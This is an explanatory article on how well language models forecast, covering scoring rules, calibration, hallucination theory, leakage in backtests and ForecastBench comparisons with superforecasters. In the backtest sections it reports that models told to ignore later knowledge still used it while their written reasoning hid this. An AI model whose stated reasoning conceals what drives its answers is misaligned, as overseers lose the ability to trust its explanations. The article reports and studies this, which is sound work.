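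A closed question asks for a label, a number or a probability, and someone can eventually look up the outcome. In spring 2026 Metaculus, a company that runs public forecasting tournaments, scored 173 forecasting bots on 297 such questions, including whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026 and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus's own bots gave an LLM the question, some background, the exact criteria for a yes, a summary of recent news and the date. The LLM could reason at length but had to end with a probability. A program can read that number and compare it with the outcome, even if the reasoning is vague.

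A program can also score bots' answers to questions about quantities. According to Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, the tournaments have also included numeric and multiple-choice questions since early 2025, and a bot must answer these by spreading its probability over all the possible answers.

Closed questions can still be ambiguous. Somebody has to write criteria that settle the borderline cases, and Metaculus left out questions with faulty criteria when it compared bots with people. But the same difficulty arises in scoring a human forecaster or a physics model. Denning's premise applies much more to the explanation that comes with a forecast, which a reader may find persuasive for bad reasons, than to the forecast itself.

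### Scores that reward honest probabilities

If an LLM gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen 30% of the time. Testers therefore have to score many forecasts together. They also have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggerated probabilities.

Suppose a scorer codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and sets the penalty to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If he says 100% instead, he expects a penalty of only 0.30, so he does better by overstating his confidence.

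Squaring the distance fixes this. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The rule works for an LLM even if it makes no sense to ask what the LLM believes, because q can be how often events of that kind happen.

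The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that then happens, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score, whose maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum.

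Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average, 0.18, is the Brier score. Always forecasting 0.5 would give a worse score, 0.25.

A score from three questions proves very little, since it would have been below 0.05 if the second event had happened too. Even with a few dozen questions, chance affects the score a lot. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* discusses the combined forecasts of Metaculus's users on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, which had a Brier score of 0.207. In a simulation that treated each forecast as the true probability, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

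### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score because his probabilities are too high or too low, or because he can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to separate the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

The tester groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and f, the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

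Suppose an LLM gives a 70% probability to each of 50 events, of which 30 happen, and 20% to each of another 50, of which 10 happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 70% forecasts are ten percentage points too high. These are half of all the forecasts, so the miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The shares that happened in the two groups, 60% and 20%, each differ from 40% by twenty points, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.005 − 0.04 = 0.205.

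An LLM that answered 40% to all hundred questions would have perfect calibration and no resolution, and would score 0.24. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Calibration is the easier of the two to repair, because the tester can adjust the forecasts without changing the model. In the example, reading every 70% as 60% would improve the score to 0.20. A common method, logistic recalibration (also known as Platt scaling), converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies this by one number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. With a multiplier of one half and nothing added, a 90% forecast, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of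 3 to 1, or 75%. The tester chooses the two numbers to fit questions whose outcomes she knows, and should check the result on other questions.

Metaculus used this method to recalibrate bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvements were statistically clear but not large. If recalibration removed all the miscalibration on the yes-or-no questions, the bots' probabilities had typically been off by about 13 percentage points, because the square root of 0.016 is about 0.13. Recalibration adjusts every 70% forecast in the same way, so it can't show which of those events will happen.

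Part of the miscalibration may come from how developers train LLMs. In the first stage of training, pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token of existing text. Kalai and colleagues show that this objective penalises any miscalibration that a simple rescaling of the probabilities would remove. Developers then adjust the model, for example by rewarding answers that people like, and this later training doesn't impose the same penalty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice test differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average before the later training, and by about seven afterwards.

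Those were the network's internal probabilities for the letters A to D, on questions with settled answers. A "70%" that an LLM writes about next month's election is a different kind of output, and good calibration on the multiple-choice questions is only weak evidence that such written forecasts are well calibrated.

### How often language models state falsehoods

Denning relies even more on hallucination than on fuzziness. In November he wrote that most LLMs appear to hallucinate less than 5% of the time in general use, but that the rate can exceed 70% in narrow domains such as law or science. His June column had put the rate at about 15% at best. He doesn't cite a source for any of these figures.

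Denning's highest figure resembles a result in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), which tested LLMs on specific questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. The models hallucinated between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2). His lowest figure resembles scores published by Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents, which asks LLMs to summarise short documents and counts the summaries that contain unsupported claims. The 15% has no obvious source. Denning may have had other tests in mind, but these two would explain why his figures are so far apart. An LLM can check a summary against the document it has been given, but it has nothing to check against when it answers from memory about an obscure case.

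Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published more recent results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, which OpenAI had selected to be hard for its GPT-4 models. They also tested a check in which the model answers each question twice and declines to answer if it judges that the two answers disagree. They report each model's accuracy and its score when each wrong answer loses a point. The difference between the two is the share of questions the model got wrong.

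| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly, because a model can also decline to answer. The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds but lowered its accuracy by ten points. Claude knew far fewer of the answers than Gemini, but it gave almost as few wrong ones because it declined a third of the questions without being made to check.

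A hallucination rate also depends on what the tester divides by. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives about 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. The site appears to have divided a hallucination rate of 86% by an accuracy of 57%, both from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. But accuracy is a share of all the questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model failed to get right. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and answered 86% of the other 43% incorrectly. Its wrong answers were therefore 37% of the total, or about 0.65 for every correct answer.

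*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted metric or dataset captures hallucination as a whole, so a single hallucination rate for LLMs in general means little. But each of these tests gives a usable rate for one model on one kind of question. The differences between these rates are good evidence that a user should want the rate for her own kind of question.

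### What the theory of hallucination proves

Denning says that hallucination is inherent in the design of LLMs. Kalai and Vempala proved something close to this for arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from a general rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors. A true statement of this kind that is missing from the training text looks just like a huge number of false ones.

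They call a model calibrated if, roughly speaking, it produces statements about as often as they occur in natural text. Natural text keeps supplying new facts about people's lunches, so a calibrated model must produce new statements about lunches too, and nearly all of them will be false. To estimate how many, Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next fact in a sample will be new is close to the share of facts that have appeared exactly once so far. The theorem then states that, with probability of at least 99%,

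hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms

One of the small terms shrinks as the training set grows, and the other is tiny if false statements far outnumber true ones. If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They consider using the model to sort valid answers from invalid ones in a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, again minus a term for miscalibration and a usually small correction. A model can't sort right birthdays from wrong ones for a person whose birthday never appears in the training data, so it will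 often write a wrong one. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

These proofs don't depend on how the model produces its text. In his June column, Denning blamed hallucination on the feedback loop. Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over whole documents is equivalent to a series of next-word probabilities, so producing one word at a time creates no statistical pressure to hallucinate. They allow that generating text this way could still cause problems for a transformer with limited computing power.

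The theorem also doesn't cover many of the hallucinations people complain about. Published articles are usually mentioned many times, so the theorem doesn't explain why LLMs invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database. The theorem requires assumptions about the facts missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough, unless the probabilities of the unseen facts are sufficiently regular.

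A model can avoid the hallucinations the theorem predicts by abstaining, but it then answers fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai and Vempala also write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

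Kalai and colleagues think LLMs would abstain more often if testers graded them differently. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, a wrong answer should lose three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain in the second case.

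In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models about penalties of three and nine points. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. This is strong evidence of overconfidence. The evidence that training under the new grading would reduce hallucination is weaker, because the experiment tested only whether the grading favours a model that checks itself. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in hallucination being a fixable, industry-wide problem, though anyone can check the proofs.

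Kalai and Vempala's calibration is also different from a forecaster's. Asked for a stranger's birthday, a model that is calibrated in their sense will often give a date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A forecaster who gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 is calibrated in the ordinary sense and hasn't said anything false. A proper scoring rule rewards her for expressing her doubt in her probabilities, whereas the usual tests reward a guess. The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on the Brier score of an LLM that states probabilities.

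### How a false statement spoils a forecast

A hallucination is an error about an existing fact, while a poor forecast is a bad probability for something that nobody can know yet. An LLM can make either mistake without the other. It might get a finance minister's name wrong but still give a sensible probability that the budget will pass, or get every fact right but consistently overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Denning's argument depends on hallucinations causing poor forecasts, which they sometimes do.

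People who build bots for Metaculus's tournaments often report that a bot mistakes an open question for a resolved one. The bot might read an article about a planned merger, conclude that the merger has gone through, and answer 99%. If the true chance was 10%, its expected Brier penalty is (0.99 − 0.10)² + 0.09 = 0.88, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. One such mistake in every fifty questions adds about 0.016 to the average score, which would cancel the gain Metaculus got from recalibration.

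Metaculus tries to prevent this by stating in its prompt that the criteria for a yes "have not yet been satisfied". Some bot makers also cap their bots' forecasts to prevent near-certainty. A cap makes little difference under the Brier score but more under the logarithmic score, where lowering a forecast from 99% to 95% reduces the penalty for a miss from 4.6 to 3.0.

The Brier score includes this damage whether or not anyone reads the reasoning, but it is an average, so it is less helpful to someone about to act on a single forecast. A bot that has misread the news is most confident in its worst forecasts, so that person would do well to check whether the event has already happened.

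### Adding fractions

In the November column, Denning uses adding fractions as an example of bad reasoning by LLMs. He writes that they give "astonishingly bad results" when the denominators differ, and get the sum wrong again after the user corrects them, but he doesn't name a model or a test. Each sum has one correct answer, such as seven twelfths for a third plus a quarter, so anyone can give an LLM a thousand of them and count the mistakes.

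LLMs have failed at tasks as easy as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to LLMs processing text as tokens of several letters rather than as single letters. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn from examples, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for LLMs to hallucinate about it.

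By late 2025, when Denning's column appeared, the best models could already add long lists of numbers. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could do more than 2,000 additions in one turn. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and the contest's graders gave it a gold-medal score. Neither result tests fractions, and a model that solves hard problems may still get an easy one wrong. But Denning's claim is very hard to believe as a general description of leading LLMs, even at the time he wrote it.

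An LLM may correctly calculate that 3 of the last 40 bills of some kind, or 7.5%, became law, but the accuracy of its forecast for the next bill also depends on whether that bill is like those 40.

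## What tests on past events can and cannot show

The quickest way to test how well an LLM predicts what will happen to bills is to ask it about bills that Congress has already dealt with. In this test, called a backtest, the tester picks a past date, asks the LLM to predict events after it, and scores the answers immediately because she knows the outcomes. Economists routinely backtest their statistical models, and their tests can be fair because they choose which years of data to fit a model to. But an LLM's developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of text, usually undisclosed, that may include the outcomes. Researchers call this leakage, and it violates the first condition of a held-out test, that the test examples played no part in training.

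Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 and asked whether each one passed. It was right 91.2% of the time about the House and 92.5% about the Senate. They attributed this accuracy to leakage, meaning that the training data included the outcomes. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that it predicted the outcomes or that it remembered them.

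Their other check is more convincing. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest, and it completed 344 of them exactly. Some descriptions may be formulaic enough to guess, and reproducing a bill's description doesn't prove that the model had learned the bill's outcome. Still, the model had very likely trained on many of these descriptions, and text about a bill often mentions what happened to it.

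### When a score on past events is valid

Ludwig and colleagues treat the LLM as a black box and ask when its average error on a researcher's sample matches its average error on the whole population she cares about. Each text in that population either was or wasn't in the training data. Let q be the probability of a text's actual status, and s the same probability given that the researcher sampled the text. The sample gives the right answer, on average, if and only if

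average of (s/q − 1) × loss = 0

where the loss is the penalty for the model's forecast on that text. The term in brackets is zero if the researcher's choice of a text says nothing about whether the developer trained on it.

Suppose a developer trained a model on half of all documents of some kind, and the model's Brier score is 0.05 on those and 0.25 on the rest. Its score on the whole population is 0.15. A researcher tests the model on a popular dataset, 90% of which was in the training text, and measures a score of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07. The ratio s/q is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the documents the model trained on and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the others, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.08, which equals her error of 0.07 − 0.15.

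She could fix this by drawing documents at random from a complete list, which would give her 0.15 on average, the right figure for that list. The model will have trained on none of next year's documents, however, so its score on them would be closer to 0.25. Testing how well a model forecasts therefore requires documents it can't have seen. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using unpublished confidential records, or documents that appeared after the developer released the model with fixed weights.

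They think closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude don't allow the second option, because the companies don't disclose their training data and may keep adjusting the models. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) are less strict in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They point out that most providers label each version and don't change its weights after release, so the release date is a safe upper limit on how recent its training data can be.

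### How outcomes get into a backtest

Many testers use the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer says its knowledge stops, rather than its release date. GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023 and normally answers that it has no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that the answer might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

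A model may also know less about the months just before its stated cutoff. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past economic statistics. For most of the series they checked, its errors roughly doubled over the year before its stated cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months. The software around a model can also supply information from after the cutoff. The standing instructions for one version of Claude, whose training stopped in November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using the release date instead.

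Search engines can also reveal the outcomes of past events during a test, because most forecasting systems look up the news. Google and its rivals can limit results to pages from before a given date, but publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles carry new sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won in October.

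Even genuinely old pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021. Filtering out articles that mention later events won't fix this. A search engine built only from older methods would avoid the problem, but it would also find less.

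A model can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that the question is in the test. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could already know the answer only if it was no. A model that knows the year of the test could work this out without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

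Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports make worse tests, because newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the question itself can hint at the answer. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions like these without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing.

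A different kind of leakage spoils comparisons with people. Many test questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which display the public's forecasts for months. A system that finds the current market price and repeats it will match the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on that price. They also say they have no proof that any of these faults inflated other researchers' published scores.

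### Telling a model to forget

If a model's training data includes the outcome, a tester can tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, as many economists have done. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine LLMs with 477 resolved questions from Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 after all of them. The team told the models to use only information available before 2023. If the instruction worked, each model should have done about equally well on both groups, provided the groups were equally hard.

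The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length before answering, still four or five times as much as Metaculus's bots gained from recalibration. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so many people write about elections and wars.

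To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although it did slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen. This is only one pair of models, but difficulty can't explain the result, because both answered the same questions.

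A tester also cannot detect the leak by reading the model's reasoning. Under the instruction, more than 98% of the written reasoning avoided any reference to later events, and the models that referred to them least had the largest gaps. Ludwig and colleagues also tried this kind of instruction, and GPT-4o still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, compared with 344 without it. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

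The Federal Reserve experiments suggest why it is so hard for a model to follow an instruction to use only what was known at an earlier date. The US government publishes a first estimate of economic growth each quarter and revises it later, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first estimate for the latest quarter. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for first estimates, its answers were best described as a blend of about two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure. When they asked for revised figures, the blend was about 40% first estimate. Training text rarely makes clear which version the writer meant, so the model may not be able to separate what was known at the time from what was learned later.

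Claude was also imprecise about when figures came out. Crane and colleagues took 13 monthly indicators and, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, asked Claude ten times which month's figure was the newest available. They counted a day as a failure if, for at least one indicator, more than half of the answers named a figure that wasn't out yet. This happened on 20.2% of days, though no single indicator failed on more than 7%. For dates in early January 2015, for instance, Claude was confident that the December unemployment rate was already out, but it came out unusually late, on the 9th.

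Crane and colleagues then asked Claude to forecast from past dates using only what people knew then. Its errors were similar to those of professional forecasters and often a little smaller. They think that leakage improved the forecasts while the model's poor memory made them worse, and that the two effects partly cancelled out. A tester could easily have accepted such a believable result, so a score that isn't suspiciously good is weak evidence that a backtest was free of leakage.

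In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe a check that doesn't need the outcomes. They gave an LLM the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures as of a past date, told it to use no other knowledge from the previous three years or later, and asked for a forecast a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same numbers but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have only the numbers and some general economics to go on, so changing the date should not have affected its forecast.

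Changing the date in the prompt made a large difference to the forecasts of all three models tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The test used 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. Given the figures for November 2008 and the real date, the models tended to predict a recession, but when the date was changed to 2030, they put more emphasis on inflation and gave higher forecasts. DeepSeek's explanations often showed no sign that the date had influenced its forecasts, and only comparing the versions revealed the effect.

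A model's forecasts might change with the date for reasons other than leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by switching between future dates, where there was nothing to leak. The forecasts usually changed much less than in the main test, though some of Qwen3's changed about as much. They also warn that passing the test wouldn't prove a model is free of leakage.

They also raise a problem that would remain even if the instruction worked perfectly. An LLM's training data includes a great deal about the months leading up to May 2021, such as the policies governments were trying and what people expected from them. For a date after its training, the model has only the background that the user or a search engine supplies. A backtest without any leakage could therefore still give too high a score.

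### Two claims to match people

In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a report called *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. After they recalibrated their system's forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd. They did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, and before recalibration the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

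The lead was also very small for 177 questions. If the difference between the two penalties had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.004, or twice the lead. The system relied on date-restricted search and GPT-4o's stated cutoff, both of which can let in information from after the forecast date. Danny Halawi, another forecasting researcher, tested the system informally on different questions in September 2024 and did not get the same result. This evidence did not justify the title.

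Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make a more careful claim in *AIA Forecaster*. They work for the investment firm Bridgewater, which has an interest in forecasting well and in being known for it. In their system, several LLM agents separately search the news and each give a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements, runs more searches to resolve them, and produces a single forecast. A final recalibration moves the forecast further from 50%, because the team found that LLMs hedge too much.

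They tested the system on past questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records. Alur and colleagues describe the two scores as statistically indistinguishable, which is fair. On 1,610 harder questions from actively traded prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone, which shows that the system wasn't merely copying the market.

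Alur and colleagues looked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. The share of questions affected could be much larger, because one forecast draws on many results. If the agents read 50 results for each question and leaks were spread evenly, the chance of at least one leak per question would be 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many of them wouldn't reveal the answer, so the effect on the score may well be small. A reader needs to know how much the score changes without the affected questions, which the percentage of results doesn't measure.

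The system also forecast open markets in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. It scored about 0.100, which was competitive with the market price, but the paper acknowledges that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate. No superforecasters took part, so the claim that the system equals them still rests on the backtest.

### What backtests are good for

A backtest that uses only events after a model's release avoids the worst of these problems, provided that its searches also exclude later information. But it leaves few events to test on. Developers now train models on text from closer to the release date and replace them sooner, so the period between a model's cutoff and the present keeps shrinking. A tester with three months of events can only ask questions that resolve within three months, and success on those may not extend to longer forecasts.

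Events from the same few months also tend to depend on one another, which breaks another condition of the held-out test. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with repeated flips of a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Nobody knows which side it favours. An honest forecaster gives heads 50% and has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69 per flip. A gambler who always gives the same side a two-thirds chance has a penalty of 0.64 if the coin favours that side and 0.87 if it doesn't. The gambler does worse on average but has a half chance of beating the honest forecaster. Similarly, if a tester compares dozens of LLMs over a period dominated by one election, the top model may have won because its bias happened to suit the result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

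Some researchers get around the shortage of clean events by training models only on dated text. Songrun He and colleagues built a series of language models, each trained only on text written up to a certain year, so a tester can try the 2010 model on events from 2011 without its training data leaking the outcomes. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading LLMs because training a new one for every year is so expensive. A good result would validate the small model but provide little evidence about the leading LLMs that people want to use.

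Developers have less demanding uses for backtests. They mostly want to know whether one design beats another, and they can't wait months for each answer. If leakage helps both designs equally, the better one should still score higher. But leakage may not help them equally, since a system that searches more thoroughly will also find more leaks.

Some systems developed using past questions have gone on to do well on open ones. The company Mantic uses backtests to choose between designs and has placed highly in live tournaments, though entrants who never ran a backtest have done so too. Another company, Lightning Rod, trained an LLM, Foresight-32B, on past questions. This is risky because one question can reveal the answer to another, as when a question about who won an election reveals who won the primary. The company reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions,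 compared with 0.211 for a model about seven times the size.

Foresight-32B later took first place in a live contest on sports. In a ForecastBench ranking from 20 April 2026, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces, it scored 67.2 on an index where higher is better, while the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9. Lightning Rod's backtest had correctly identified a strong system, but comparing it with a larger LLM couldn't show how far it would trail the best human forecasters.

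## How language models have done on questions about the future

ForecastBench is a prospective test, meaning that entrants submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes cannot leak to them. Foresight-32B trailed the superforecasters on it in April 2026. Metaculus runs another series of prospective tests, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. People were clearly ahead in both until 2025, but by the second half of 2026 testers could no longer reliably distinguish the best LLM systems from skilled people by their accuracy. How useful this result is to a user depends on how well those people could forecast and how much the systems relied on market prices set by other people.

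### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which the Institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants normally receive the latest value of the statistic or a recent market price with each question.

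A program checks every night which questions have resolved and updates the rankings. It scores the two types of question separately and averages the results. New entrants appear in the main ranking after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate requires about that many days of forecasts. A preliminary ranking, which covers only dataset questions, includes entrants after about ten days.

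Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so a plain Brier score would favour entrants who got easier questions. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this estimate is the Brier penalty for the market price. If one system gets a penalty of 0.09 where the market's was 0.16, and another gets 0.02 where the market's was 0.01, their adjusted scores are −0.07 and +0.01. The first system did better, despite its larger raw penalty. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every entrant's skill together, using the questions that entrants have in common.

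Since March 2026 the Institute has published its results as a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, gives the formula:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. To turn an adjusted score into an index, the program first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. In August 2026 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of −0.0173 on market questions, and the average difficulty was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596 and its square root is 0.244, so their index was 100 × (1 − 0.244) = 75.6.

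### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters had the best difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.081 (lower is better). The best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, which was two years older, scored 0.131. The median forecast of a group from the general public had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that LLMs would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

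The Institute then invited outside teams to enter any system they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by early 2026. Entries from xAI and Cassi AI, a forecasting startup, tied for second place. xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model a few search and programming tools, ran it eight times on each question and averaged the answers. Cassi AI built a longer process that splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several LLMs and has another LLM combine them.

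The published scores of all entrants shift as more questions resolve, so the gap between two entrants in the same ranking is more informative than one entrant's scores on two dates. For the same reason, Grok's score of 0.102 and GPT-4.5's October score of 0.101 look similar but are not directly comparable.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's newest entry was the top AI system, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The p-value for the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market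 questions.

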